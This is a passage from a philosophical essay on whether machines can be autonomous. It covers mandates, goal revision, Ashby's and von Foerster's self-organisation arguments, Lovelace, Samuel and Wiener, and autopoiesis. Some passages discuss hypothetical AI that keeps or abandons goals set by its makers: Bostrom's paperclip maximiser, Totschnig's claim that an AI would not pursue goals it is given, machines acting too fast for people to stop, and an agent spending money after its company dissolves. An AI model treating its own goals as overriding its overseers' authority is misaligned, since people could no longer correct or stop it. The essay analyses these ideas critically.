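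Fischer makes a similar point about people in *Zygote Argument Remixed*. He imagines that Ernie's parents conceive him in the ordinary way but have intentions as specific as Diana's about what he will do in thirty years. Fischer thinks their intentions are irrelevant to whether the adult Ernie is responsible. If he is right, it is hard to see why Diana's should matter. Another compatibilist reply accepts that Ernie isn't responsible, but says that Diana's effective intention is what separates him from ordinary people. This reply would count against a programmed agent only if its designer had intended a particular act and made sure it would happen.

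Mickelson suggests that Ernie's failure to create himself undermines his freedom, and that deterministic laws are not the reason for this failure. The same would be true of every programmed agent, but also of every person. Requiring self-creation leads to the regress that Galen Strawson described, in which people would already need a self to make one.

These cases mainly concern freedom and responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* warns against treating even those two as the same question, so applying the cases to autonomy requires some caution. They do show that "the designer installed it" is a weak objection on its own, because any version strong enough to exclude all programmed agents seems to exclude people as well. The shop agent still falls far short of Ernie structurally, since it only looks for waste, while he can deliberate about whatever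 matters to him.

An agent's history may still matter when someone overrides motivations it already has. The programmer gave this agent its first motivations, and the rival who broke into the computer later overrode them. Someone could therefore accept Fischer's point about how an agent begins and still say that the rival's interference made this agent less self-governing.

### When nobody is left in charge

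*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, September 2026), a theoretical paper from the company Wyrde AI, proposes a definition of autonomy in which the origin of an agent's goals is irrelevant. An agent is delegated if somebody holds a mandate over it, which is a record of what the agent may do on that person's behalf that the person created and can revoke. If nobody holds a mandate, the agent is autonomous, whether it generated its goals, received them from its maker, or took them over from somebody who gave up all authority over them. Under this definition, a self-driving car is delegated if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip, however well it drives alone.

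Ferreira distinguishes this authority from ownership. The owner keeps the agent running and can switch it off, but this power alone doesn't give the owner authority over what the agent does. An autonomous agent can therefore have an owner, who is responsible for it.

A program that nobody holds a mandate over is not necessarily autonomous under Ferreira's definition, because an autonomous system must first be an agent. An agent has standing commitments, perceives its situation, judges what matters in it, selects behaviour within constraints, and adjusts in response to feedback. Suppose the mail-order company goes bankrupt and dissolves, but its computer stays on and the sorting program still makes its two hundred copies every night. Nobody holds a mandate over the program any more, but it starts when the clock reaches a certain time, without judging whether anything needs doing. Ferreira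 would classify it as an "unmandated system".

Suppose the same computer runs a purchasing agent that meets these conditions. It tracks prices, judges when stock is worth buying, learns from the results, and can spend the money left in an account that everyone has overlooked. While the company existed, the agent was delegated. When the company dissolved and nobody took over its authority, the agent became autonomous, though nothing inside it had changed.

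An agent could conceivably become autonomous because of a change outside it, just as a woman can become a widow in her sleep when her husband dies. But it is strange to say that an agent gains self-government when the shop it buys stock for ceases to exist and it keeps buying. Luck and d'Inverno would say that the agent isn't autonomous if it only adopted its goals from the company. Castelfranchi could say that it has become autonomous from the manager about what it buys, but not from the programmer about the policy it follows.

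Less complete forms of abandonment are harder to classify. If the manager has forgotten about the agent, she can still revoke the mandate, so the agent remains delegated. If she has lost the password, she still has the right to revoke the mandate but cannot make the agent comply. If authority means having the right, an agent that nobody can stop may still be delegated, while one that any visitor could unplug is autonomous if nobody has the right to revoke its mandate. If authority means having the power, losing a password is enough to make an agent autonomous. The first reading fits better with Ferreira's distinction between a mandate and an off switch, but under it autonomy depends on who is entitled to revoke the mandate and has little to do with who can control the agent.

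The definition also treats the designer's role oddly. Ferreira's example of an autonomous agent learns a game by playing against itself, but its designers chose winning as its goal and could presumably choose another. Ferreira would probably answer that a designer's objective isn't a mandate, because the agent isn't playing on anyone's behalf. The definition helps establish whom an agent must answer to, but it was never meant to identify which goals are the agent's own.

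### Whether an AI could revise its final goal

People get many of their goals from parents and teachers, but they sometimes reconsider those goals and drop them. Perhaps an agent's goals are its own if it can reconsider and drop them, wherever they came from. Totschnig argues that an AI could change even its final goal, the one that all its other goals serve. He regards this ability as autonomy in the full philosophical sense.

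He opposes a view that he finds in Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and other writers on the long-term risks of AI. He calls it the finality argument, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. A rational agent has a well-defined final goal, because without one it would have no reason to do one thing rather than another.
2. It judges every possible action by that goal, including the action of changing the goal.
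3. Changing the goal makes the agent less likely to achieve it.
4. Therefore a rational agent never changes its final goal.

Bostrom's best-known illustration is an AI whose final goal is to make paper clips. It becomes far more intelligent than people, keeps its goal, and turns the universe into paper clips.

Totschnig considers two quick objections to the argument and finds neither conclusive. The first is that people sometimes change their final goals. Defenders of the argument reply that evolution gave people competing drives, so they never had a single final goal. The second is that sticking to an absurd goal seems unintelligent. Defenders reply that we shouldn't judge machines by human standards.

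His main objection is that a goal isn't separate from an agent's understanding of the world, partly because that understanding determines what the goal means. Suppose the AI has used up all the paper and all the people who might have clipped it together. It would have to decide whether an object with the right shape is still a paper clip. If it concludes that the object isn't, it has a reason to stop before it reaches that point. Precise definitions don't remove the problem, since physicists define even the metre in terms of light, vacuum and the second, and their theories about these might turn out to be wrong. Chemists once believed that burning things released a substance called phlogiston. If someone ordered us to collect as much of it as possible, we would have to decide how to interpret the order.

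Totschnig is right that learning can change what an agent does even when the wording of its goal stays the same. His claim that this is autonomy for all practical purposes is less clearly right. The sorting program's rule is that less time is better. On a computer with many processors, "time" could mean how long the shop waits for the list or the processors' total working time. A cleverer program might notice this and settle on one meaning. But it would be trying to work out what the rule requires, as a judge interprets a law without making a new one. If it misunderstood the rule, it still would not have given itself a new one.

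Totschnig also argues that an AI with a general understanding of the world would understand what goals are and know that a goal has authority only if some value supports it. It would therefore adopt only goals that seemed valid to it. Philosophers disagree about whether values come from the objective world, reason, evolution or the agent's own will, but Totschnig expects that the AI would change its original goal whichever theory is right.

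The weak step in the argument is the move from understanding values to caring about them. An anthropologist can understand what a code of honour demands, and why people feel bound by it, without feeling bound herself. An AI might likewise understand that people want values to support their goals, and still keep its own goal of making paper clips. A defender of the finality argument can add that discovering a goal to be groundless matters only to an agent that already wants well-grounded goals. That desire is then the agent's real final goal, and it hasn't changed. Totschnig could reply that this assumes the separation between goals and understanding that he rejects.

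I don't think either side can settle this by argument alone.

Much depends on the agent's design, and the finality argument covers only agents with a single, well-defined final goal. Totschnig set out to show that a fully autonomous AI is possible, and his objections make it harder to rule out. But he also says we can be sure that a general AI won't pursue just any goal we give it. To support that claim, he would need to show that such an AI must care whether its goals are valid.

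### Hard choices

An agent can also revise its objectives without replacing its final goal, by deciding which objectives matter more. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2026) argues that people can do this and current AI agents can't. The central example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying home with his elderly mother. The student found neither option better, but they weren't equally good either. If they had been, a small improvement to one would have made it the better option, yet a slightly greater contribution to the war wouldn't have settled the matter for him. Philosophers call such options incommensurable.

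Wang first argues that agents designed as optimisers can't recognise choices of this kind. A self-driving car's planning software typically weights safety, comfort, progress and energy use, and combines them into a single score. One score is always higher than, lower than or equal to another, so the software can't represent two options as incommensurable. Other methods list every option for which no alternative does better on one objective without doing worse on another. But a choice between options on such a list can still be easy, such as the choice between preventing an atrocity and eating a piece of cake.

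Wang suggests a possible remedy, which we can apply to the shop. Suppose the sorting program must choose between a fast routine that uses a lot of memory and a slower one that uses little. The programmer could give it several scoring rules, each weighting speed and memory slightly differently. The program picks a routine if all the rules favour it, and otherwise reports that the choice is hard.

According to Wang, an agent that recognises a hard choice resolves it only if it comes to prefer one option through deliberation. If the student had tossed a coin, he would still have had no preference. By deliberating and deciding to fight, he would have made himself into someone to whom fighting mattered more. Wang states as fact, without trying to prove it, that no known technology lets AI agents change their objectives in a comparable way.

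The argument about scores doesn't apply directly to large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Wang accepts this, but argues that a model recommending Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday is only playing the part of a decision-maker, because it doesn't have the goal of enjoying the seafood or saving money. The conclusion about agents built on language models therefore depends on this further claim, which is more controversial than the point about scores.

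Wang also acknowledges that some systems can, to a limited extent, modify their own reward models, the part that scores their results. Wang replies that people designed the higher-level procedures that govern these changes, and did so for their own purposes, whereas human self-revision usually doesn't serve the purposes of any higher being. But people didn't design their own ability to deliberate either. They got it from evolution and their upbringing, so the remaining difference is that a machine's designers had purposes and evolution had none. If Fischer is right that a maker's intentions are irrelevant, this difference can't show that a machine's revisions aren't its own. Wang could still make the more modest claim that present systems revise their objectives much less freely than people do, and accepts that it is too early to say they could never do so as freely.

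## Arguments that no machine can be independent

If some older arguments work, whether a machine can be independent does not depend on future technology. Ashby argued that no machine can change the rule it runs on. The physicist Heinz von Foerster argued that no system can organize itself without help from its surroundings. Writers from Ada Lovelace to Galen Strawson have given reasons to think that nothing can be its own author. Each of these arguments could be summarized as "no machine is really independent", but they rule out different things.

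### A machine cannot change its own rule

Ashby was a British psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. For him, a machine has a set of possible states and a rule that takes each state to the next. A simple traffic light has the states red, green and amber, and its rule takes red to green, green to amber, and amber to red. He called this rule the machine's organisation, so a self-organising machine would have to change its own rule. Ashby (1962), in *Principles of the self-organizing system*, argued that no machine does this. A page of reading notes, *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, summarises the argument, which runs as follows:

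1. A machine's organisation is the rule that takes each of its states to the next.
2. To organise itself, a machine must therefore change this rule.
3. If the change depends only on the machine's own state, the full rule was always "do this in some states and that in others", and the full rule has not changed.
4. If the change depends on something outside the machine, the machine did not change its rule by itself.
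5. If we redraw the boundary so that the outside thing counts as part of the machine, the larger machine has one constant rule, as in step 3.
6. Therefore no machine changes its own rule.

For example, a number x starts at 0 and changes by an amount p at every tick of a clock. When x is 0, p becomes +1, and when x is 3, p becomes −1. So x climbs to 3 and returns to 0 every six ticks.

| Tick | x | p | Next x |
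|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | +1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | +1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Someone who can see only x will notice that 3 follows 2 near the start of the cycle but 1 follows 2 near the end, and will conclude that the rule has changed from "go up" to "go down". Someone who can see both x and p will disagree, because each of the six pairs in the cycle always has the same successor. For example, (2, +1) always leads to (3, −1), and (2, −1) always leads to (1, −1). If the machine is x alone, then p changed its rule from outside, but if the machine is x and p together, its rule stayed the same.

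The sorting program fits the same pattern. It may sort the customer list by different steps in March and in April. If the machine is only the sorting routine, the nightly run replaced it from outside. If the machine is the whole program, its rule has always been to sort with the current routine and replace that routine whenever a copy does better. This larger rule still takes clock readings as input, so step 5 would need a wider boundary.

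Adding chance makes no difference. If p changed sign at random, with a probability of one in ten at each tick, the rule would give fixed odds for each next state instead of a single next state.

In *More on self-organisation varieties*, Berrisford (2017) quotes Ashby distinguishing two meanings of "self-organising". In the first, separate parts become joined, as when a crystal grows, which Ashby found "perfectly straightforward". In the second, a machine changes from a bad way of behaving to a good one. Ashby denied that any machine could do this unless it was coupled to another machine.

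He also rejected the common claim that machines cannot select. In a passage in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Self-Organization*, he pointed out that most of a system's states are unstable, so as the system settles into a stable one, it leaves many states and stays in a few. He counted this as selection in a purely objective sense and thought every isolated system with constant laws did it. According to the reading notes, that is an overstatement, since some chaotic systems wander through nearly all their possible states and never settle.

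Ashby's homeostat, an adaptive machine, shows how a machine can seem to reorganise itself. It had a few essential variables that had to stay within safe limits. If a change in its surroundings pushed them out of range, a higher level of the machine randomly reset the lower level's connections. The homeostat survived only if the new connections worked. Jeffrey Goldstein, introducing a reprint of Ashby's paper, explains that the novelty came from this random resetting, and that Ashby saw no need for an innate tendency to change. An observer who saw only the lower level would see a machine that rewired itself until it could cope, but someone who saw both levels would see that the rewiring followed a fixed procedure.

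Ashby's argument excludes a system that changes the complete rule governing it, which covers everything that affects the system's next state. It doesn't exclude a system that has no designer or needs no power, because the argument doesn't involve either. It also applies to more than machines in the everyday sense. Goldstein says that Ashby meant it to cover living organisms too, and the steps work just as well for a dog or an economy.

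### Changing at one level and constant at another

The best reply is that "it changes its own rule" can be true at one level of description and false at another. A level of description is a choice of which variables count as the system's state. In the example, the rule for x changes at the third tick, while the rule for the pair stays the same. Both statements are true because they are about different sets of variables.

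Gershenson and Heylighen, in *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?*, defend a general version of this reply. They think that self-organisation is a way of looking at systems, not a special kind of system. They are mainly concerned with gains in order, not changes of rule, but one of their observations applies directly to Ashby's argument. Even if every state of a system has exactly one successor, a group of states that an observer lumps together may have more than one. Ignoring p lumps (2, +1) and (2, −1) together as "2", which can then lead to either 3 or 1.

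The reply risks making self-change too common. Gershenson and Heylighen accept that any changing system counts as self-organising if the observer picks the right level and purpose, though they add that this description is often not useful. If the same is true of self-change, a pendulum changes its own rule whenever someone records its position but not its direction.

They also suggest choosing the level that leaves the least uncertainty about the next state. This criterion works against the reply in the example. Someone who knows both x and p always knows what comes next. Someone who knows only x is certain of the next step when x is 0 or 3, but when x is 1 or 2, as it is for four ticks out of six, the next step is equally likely to go either way. That makes the average uncertainty two-thirds of a bit, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The pair is therefore the better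 description, and at that level the rule is constant.

But people describe things to explain them as well as to predict them. A complete description of the shop's computer would list everything in its memory, and the programmer could do very little with it. If she wants to know why Tuesday's list was ready sooner than Monday's, the answer is that the program replaced its sorting routine overnight.

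Alan Turing had already addressed this puzzle in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). A machine's rules seem to change when it learns, but a complete set of rules would cover how it reacts after any possible history, and so couldn't change. Turing answered that learning changes less ambitious rules, which hold only for a time, and he suggested comparing them with the Constitution of the United States. Americans amend their constitution by a procedure set out in the constitution itself. Even if they never changed that procedure, it would be odd to conclude that someone else had been governing them. A fixed rule for making changes therefore doesn't show that an outsider makes the changes.

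Ashby's two papers on the subject support this reading. The earlier one, *Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System* (1947), argues for what looks like the opposite conclusion. Many people denied that a machine could be fully determinate and still reorganise itself spontaneously. Ashby thought the question mattered because the nervous system seems to do both. *Self-Organization and Artificial Life* (2019) credits him with coining the term "self-organizing system" to show that the combination is possible. According to the reading notes, his method was to include variables that stay constant for a while and then jump when other variables reach certain values. The number p behaves this way. The same example can therefore illustrate both papers, which seem to differ in which description they call "self-organising".

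Berrisford, who sides with the later Ashby, says that a machine made of two coupled machines is only ever partly self-organising, because one part always drives the changes in the other. That isn't true of x and p. The value of p determines which way x moves, but p changes only because x has reached 3 or 0. Neither can alter the turning points, however.

His tennis example has a similar difficulty. He says that two players who want to change the rules have to stop the match and agree on new ones, and that while doing so they are acting in a higher-level system. That may be true, but the higher-level system consists of the same two people, and they chose the new rules themselves.

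Ashby's argument does not settle how much a system can change about itself. The pair (x, p) follows a constant rule, and so does a processor when it carries out instructions. But the pair can only go up and down between 0 and 3, while the processor can run a payroll program and then a chess program.

### A system cannot order itself in isolation

Von Foerster's argument depends on entropy, which physicists use as a measure of disorder. Entropy reflects, roughly, how many arrangements of a thing's parts are compatible with its overall condition. The second law of thermodynamics says that the entropy of an isolated system never falls. Part of such a system can become more orderly only if the rest becomes more disorderly by at least as much. A refrigerator, for example, cools the food inside by warming the kitchen.

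In May 1959 von Foerster told a Chicago conference on self-organising systems that there were no such things. He offered this proof, reprinted in *Understanding Understanding* (von Foerster, 2003):

1. Imagine a universe inside a shell that no heat can cross, and divide it into a system and its environment.
2. If the system organises itself, its entropy falls.
3. The entropy of everything inside the shell cannot fall, so the entropy of the environment must rise.
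4. If any of the processes involved are irreversible, the universe as a whole ends up more disordered than it was before.
5. Now shrink the shell until it encloses only the system. The system's own entropy cannot fall, so it is not organising itself.
6. If some region inside the system did become more orderly, put the shell around that region and repeat the argument.
7. Therefore nothing organises itself in isolation.

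Suppose we seal the shop's computer in such a shell with a charged battery and let it sort the customer list. The names end up in order, but the battery runs down and the contents of the shell get warmer, so they are more disordered overall. If we shrink the shell until it encloses only the memory chips, the sorting stops because the battery is now outside.

Von Foerster kept using the term "self-organising system" after apparently proving that no such systems exist. He said the term is meaningless unless the system is in close contact with an environment that has available energy and order, and lives by consuming them. A self-organising system is therefore always part of something larger.

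Principia Cybernetica Web's *Self-Organizing System* reports his conclusion differently, as the claim that only organisms and their environments taken together organise themselves. This can't be right if "organise" means "lower entropy" and the two together are sealed off, because step 4 implies that the whole becomes more disordered. The organism gains order by making its environment more disordered.

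Von Foerster also wanted a way to measure order. He took one from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who called it redundancy:

R = 1 − H/Hmax

Here H is the uncertainty about which state a system is in, and Hmax is the largest value H can have. To calculate H in bits, we multiply the probability p of each state by log₂ p, add the results, and reverse the sign. If all the states are equally likely, H equals Hmax and R is 0, which means complete disorder. If the state is certain, H is 0 and R is 1, which means perfect order. For example, three names on a list can come in six orders. If all six are equally likely, H is log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits, and R is 0. After the sorting routine has run, only one order is possible, so H is 0 and R is 1.

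By this measure a system organises itself when R rises over time. Differentiating R gives the condition

H × (rate of change of Hmax) > Hmax × (rate of change of H)

The usual way to meet the condition is for H to fall while Hmax stays the same, as in the sorting example. Another way is for Hmax to rise while H stays the same. Von Foerster saw that the second way might seem to make a bucket self-organising whenever someone pours sand into it, because more grains can be arranged in more ways. He replied that H would also rise, unless someone placed every new grain in line with those already there.

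In a 1961 handout quoted by Principia Cybernetica Web, Ashby takes the stricter view that only a fall in H should count, because Hmax can increase only if someone redefines the system by changing its number of states. Suppose a dial has four positions but its pointer uses only two, each equally often. H is 1 bit, Hmax is 2 bits, and R is 0.5. If we relabel the dial with sixteen positions and the pointer still uses only two, Hmax becomes 4 bits and R rises to 0.75. Ashby's restriction sensibly excludes this increase, since the pointer behaves exactly as before.

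Even with that restriction, R depends on how an observer describes the system. Gershenson and Heylighen imagine a system with four states, a1, a2, b1 and b2. Their probabilities are 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4 at first, and 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3 later. An observer can keep all four states separate or group them in pairs. The table gives H in bits and the resulting values of R for each choice.

| States the observer distinguishes | H at first | H later | R at first | R later |
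|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 1.72 | 1.97 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Either a, or either b | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| a1 or b1, against a2 or b2 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.00 |

The same change reduces order in the first and last rows and slightly increases it in the middle row. They give a flock of simulated birds as a more natural example. If the birds start motionless and scattered, then fly towards one another at different speeds, their positions become more orderly and their velocities less so.

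This limits what we can conclude about software. The second law governs the total physical entropy of an isolated system, but R measures uncertainty about whichever variables the observer picks. A program can therefore make its data much more orderly, by a measure that its users care about, while the computer only takes in electricity and gives off heat.

### Order from noise

In his talk, von Foerster proposed an experiment that shows what a system has to take from its surroundings. He would cut a magnetic sheet into small squares and glue them to the faces of light cubes, with each square's north pole facing either outwards or inwards. The directions chosen for a cube's faces determine its type. The cubes go into a large box with tiny glass pebbles that let them move about, and somebody shakes the box.

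If every face of every cube has its north pole outwards, the cubes only repel one another. If half of the cubes are like this and the other half have a single face reversed, nearly all the cubes join in pairs, which von Foerster granted isn't very impressive. In his best case, every cube has three faces meeting at one corner with the opposite polarity to the three meeting at the opposite corner. After enough shaking, these cubes form an elaborate structure that he thought fit for an exhibition of surrealist art.

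Von Foerster called this principle "order from noise". The person shaking the box supplies energy but gives no directions, and doesn't need to know what the cubes will form. Von Foerster says that no order went into the system. That claim is hard to reconcile with his definition of a self-organising system, earlier in the same talk, as one that "eats energy and order from its environment".

The two remarks are compatible if "order" has two meanings. In the physical sense, the cubes need order from outside, because a moving arm is a more orderly source of energy than the warm air in the room, and the heat the cubes give off has to go somewhere. But the pattern they form doesn't have to come from outside. It depends on the magnets, and a machine could shake the box just as well as a person.

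But whoever glued on the magnets determined which structures the cubes could form, much as the programmer's test determines which sorting routines can win. *Self-Organization and Artificial Life* describes a field called guided self-organisation, in which researchers look for ways to design a system's behaviour so that it produces a particular outcome. A system can therefore organise itself without directions from its surroundings and still do what its designer planned.

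Von Foerster's argument shows that no system can keep gaining physical order indefinitely while nothing crosses its boundary. A battery inside the boundary only delays the point at which the gain must stop. Any system that keeps gaining order, whether a living thing or a computer, therefore needs its environment. The argument doesn't show that the environment determines what the system does with the energy it gets, and it has no bearing on whether the system is independent of its designer or operator.

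### A machine cannot be its own author

The programmer's test raises a different worry, about where a machine's instructions come from. Ada Lovelace expressed it in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never completed. The engine, she wrote, "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". It could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. Software that rewrites itself might seem to be an exception, but we can extend her remark to cover it:

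1. What a machine does follows from its instructions and its input.
2. Either the machine received its instructions from somewhere else, or it wrote them itself.
3. If it wrote them itself, it did so by following earlier instructions.
4. This series cannot go back for ever, because the machine began to run at some time.
5. Therefore the machine did not write its first instructions, and everything it wrote later came from these and from its input.

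In his 1950 paper, Turing replied to two versions of Lovelace's objection. The first is that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing asked how anyone could be sure that their own original work didn't just come from what they had been taught, or from following well-known general principles. The second is that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing said that machines often surprised him, because he calculated hastily and got things wrong. He thought this version wrongly assumed that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it, a mistake he said philosophers and mathematicians are prone to make.

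His point about surprise answers the claim that programmers know what their programs will do. The sorting program's creator wrote the test and the search method, but she could not have predicted which routine would win. His point doesn't answer the steps above, which concern where the routine came from, not who foresaw it. Every spin of a roulette wheel may surprise a gambler, but we wouldn't call the wheel the author of its numbers.

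Turing's question about teachers is more damaging, because answering it requires a reason to think that people can originate things in any way that machines can't. The question alone doesn't show that machines can originate things.

### Samuel against Wiener

Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel had a similar argument in the journal *Science* in 1960. Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written a program that learned to play checkers better than he did. It judged positions by scoring features such as the number of pieces on each side, and it adjusted the weight of each feature based on experience. Wiener, the mathematician who gave cybernetics its name, took this as evidence that machines can go beyond some of their designers' limitations. He warned that they could be dangerous as a result, partly because they might act too quickly for people to step in.

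Samuel argued in a reply, which he called a refutation, that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, it outputs only what people put into it. He wrote that its apparent intentions are either the programmer's own or derived from them by rules the programmer set. He expected programs that would modify those rules, later programs that would also change how they modified them, and even machines that would design better machines. But he held that none of them could start until somebody had given it instructions on how to proceed.

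Wiener was concerned with what machines can do and whether people can stop them in time. Samuel's reply is about where machines' aims come from, so it doesn't refute what Wiener said about danger. The checkers program chose better moves than its author would have, but it didn't determine what counted as winning. On Castelfranchi's relational view, both men can be right, because Wiener is talking about the choice of moves and Samuel about the choice of goal.

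The phrase "nothing comes out that nobody put in" is true of the sorting program only in the sense that the new routine follows from the programmer's instructions and the clock readings, and the regress supports only this sense. The programmer did not have the routine in mind and could not have written it herself. Whether a program can add information to what it started with depends on how one measures information.

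The regress rules out a machine that wrote all of its instructions, including the first, but not one that wrote all the instructions it uses today, because the earlier ones may have disappeared. Samuel wanted a stronger conclusion, that there must always be a complete gap between a machine carrying out human wishes and having a will of its own. He thought that anyone who disagreed must either believe in magic or accept that human will is an illusion and that people are as mechanical as machines. He evidently expected his readers to reject both options.

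### The same regress in people

Galen Strawson accepts something close to the second option. In *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (1994), he set out what he calls the Basic Argument, which applies the regress to people. In outline:

1. People act as they do, in the circumstances they are in, because of the way they are.
2. To be ultimately responsible for an action, a person must therefore be ultimately responsible for the way she is, at least in the mental respects that led to it.
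3. To be responsible for the way she is, she must have chosen to be that way.
4. She could make this choice only on the basis of values and preferences that she already had.
5. To be responsible for the choice, she must also have chosen those values and preferences, on the basis of still earlier ones, and so on.
6. Nobody can complete such a series, so nobody is ultimately responsible for anything they do.

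Unlike the stories of Professor Plum and Ernie, this argument doesn't involve a manipulator. It also doesn't require every event to have a cause that determines it. If part of a woman's character were due to chance, she would not have chosen that part either.

Strawson is discussing a very demanding kind of responsibility, the kind people would need for it to make sense that some of them could justly be punished with eternal torment in hell. We can adapt his argument to autonomy by asking for an equally demanding kind of self-government, in which an agent has chosen everything about itself that affects its choices. No machine could have this, for the reason Strawson gives. The sorting program could choose its own test only if it already had some standard for choosing tests.

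The obvious reply is that this argument rules out human autonomy too. Whether the reply refutes the argument depends on what someone is using the argument to show. It doesn't refute Strawson, who already applies the argument to people and accepts its conclusion that they don't have ultimate responsibility.

The reply does much more damage to Samuel's argument, which was meant to show that people have something machines lack. If the regress applies to both, it can't establish a difference between them. Samuel would need a separate reason to think that the regress doesn't apply to human will, and dismissing the alternative as incredible doesn't provide one. Wang's point that a machine's designers had purposes doesn't provide one either, because the regress doesn't depend on anyone's purpose.

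Other people are more confident that human beings can govern themselves than they are in step 2, so they can argue from human autonomy against that step. If people are autonomous, and autonomy requires choosing everything about oneself, then people have done something impossible. Autonomy must therefore require less. Ordinary usage supports this view. A woman who grew up in a strict household may reconsider its rules, keeping some and dropping the rest. Her friends would say that she now lives by her own rules, even after learning that she got her habit of questioning things from an aunt.

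This seems to me the better response, because it explains how we distinguish people who govern themselves from people who are controlled by someone else, a difference that remains even if Strawson is right about ultimate responsibility. But without step 2, anyone who wants to exclude machines can no longer do so just by pointing out that a machine did not choose its first instructions. The shop agent can't reconsider its thrift and drop it, as the woman dropped some of her family's rules. That is a much better reason to deny that it governs itself than the fact that a programmer put the thrift there.

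## Autonomy as self-maintenance

Ashby, von Foerster and Strawson each ruled out some form of complete independence. Biologists and philosophers of biology in one tradition can accept all three arguments, because they think complete independence is the wrong standard for autonomy. A bacterium starves without food, inherits its genes from a parent cell, and obeys the same physical laws as a stone. These researchers still consider it autonomous because, unlike a stone, it constantly makes and replaces its own parts.

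### Autopoiesis and closure

Maturana and Varela (1980) called this self-production "autopoiesis" in *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, first published in Spanish in 1972. For the two Chilean biologists, the word conveyed the central feature of living organisation, its autonomy. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce components, which keep the network going and form the boundary between it and its surroundings. The *Encyclopaedia Autopoietica* defines the opposite, an allopoietic system, as one whose operation results in something other than its own upkeep. A car factory is allopoietic because it produces cars rather than the factory itself.

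Varela generalised the idea in his 1979 book *Principles of Biological Autonomy*. A system has organisational closure if each of its processes helps to sustain the network of processes and depends on that network. A closed system in this sense can still take in food and expel waste. Autopoiesis is the kind of closure in which the processes produce molecules. A system could therefore be closed, and autonomous in Varela's sense, without being alive.

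Varela (1997) added that closure gives an organism a perspective from which the things it encounters matter to it. Sugar, for example, matters as food only to an organism that can use it.

Montévil and Mossio (2015) describe these dependencies more exactly by distinguishing processes, in which matter and energy change, from constraints, which guide a process but stay the same while it happens. An enzyme, for example, speeds up a chemical reaction and comes out unchanged, though it wears out eventually. A set of constraints is closed if each one depends on others in the set for its continued existence and also helps to maintain others. The constraints in a candle are not closed. The flame melts the wax that feeds it, and the wick guides the wax to the flame, but the flame burns up the wick instead of producing it.

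*Outonomy*, a project description from the Basque research group IAS-Research, draws on Moreno and Mossio's 2015 book *Biological Autonomy* in requiring an autonomous system to produce and maintain itself. It adds that the system must generate the norms by which it acts.

### What a cell makes for itself

A bacterium living on sugar meets these conditions through a cycle of production:

1. Proteins in the membrane, the thin layer around the cell, bring in sugar and other raw materials.
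2. Enzymes break down the sugar and store some of its energy in molecules that the rest of the cell can use.
3. Other enzymes use this energy to build the ingredients of new proteins and new membrane.
4. Structures called ribosomes assemble proteins according to the cell's genes. These include new enzymes, new membrane proteins and parts of new ribosomes.
5. The new material repairs and extends the membrane, which keeps the enzymes close enough together to work.

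The cell imports its sugar, salts and water, but it makes the proteins that control much of what gets in. Its products keep one another going in the sense that the cell needs enzymes to build its membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes from drifting away.

A cell does not make its first ribosomes but gets them when its parent divides. It can still have closure, which concerns how its parts maintain one another now, whatever its origin. The argument that a machine can't have written its own first instructions therefore doesn't count against this view.

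Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, use a bacterium swimming towards sugar to show where norms come from. Sugar is good for the bacterium because its metabolism needs fuel, and a poison that damages its membrane is bad for it. Nobody has to decide this. They set three conditions for being an autonomous agent:

- Individuality: the system produces or sustains itself, and so distinguishes itself from its environment.
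- Normativity: what counts as good or bad for the system follows from what it needs to continue.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is the source of its behaviour, and adjusts its dealings with the environment according to those norms.

The last condition excludes some events that benefit the system. A hospital patient gets better because a nurse looks after him, but the nurse's care isn't his action.

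### The sorting program and a data centre

The sorting program fails the test of closure. Its nightly run makes a new routine, but that routine only puts customers' names in order and does nothing to maintain the nightly run.

The programmer could add a loop by having the nightly run use the current routine to rank the two hundred copies by speed. Each routine would then help produce its successor. But it would not maintain the test, the search method or the language, so one loop is not enough for closure.

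A data centre that repairs its own faults is a harder case. Its monitoring software might detect a failing disk and copy the data to a spare, or restart a crashed server's programs on another machine. Real systems already do some of this. In *Conscientious Software*, Gabriel and Goldman mention garbage collection, which finds memory that a program no longer needs and makes it available again, and disks that predict their own errors.

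The table compares who or what does the maintenance in each case.

| What needs maintaining | Cell | Sorting program | Data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parts that do the work | The cell makes new enzymes | The nightly run replaces the routine, and people replace the hardware | Software restarts programs and switches to spare disks, but people make and install the spares |
| Whatever makes the repairs | The cell makes new ribosomes | The programmer maintains the nightly run | One monitoring program can restart another, but people correct errors in their code |
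| The boundary | The cell builds its membrane | The programmer and the operating system keep the program separate from others | People maintain the building and decide who gets access |
| The standard of success | It follows from what keeps the cell alive | The programmer wrote the test | The operator sets the targets |

The data centre does much more of its own maintenance than the sorting program does, but it uses up spare disks and does not make new ones. If the technicians stopped coming, it would become less and less able to repair itself until it had no spares left to switch to.

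We could draw the system's boundary more widely to include the technicians and the disk factory. This larger system may well maintain itself, but only because it includes people. Widening the boundary may be legitimate, and *Outonomy* proposes extending the concept of autonomy to parts of the environment that a system changes and relies on. But even if the wider system is autonomous, that doesn't make the software autonomous on its own.

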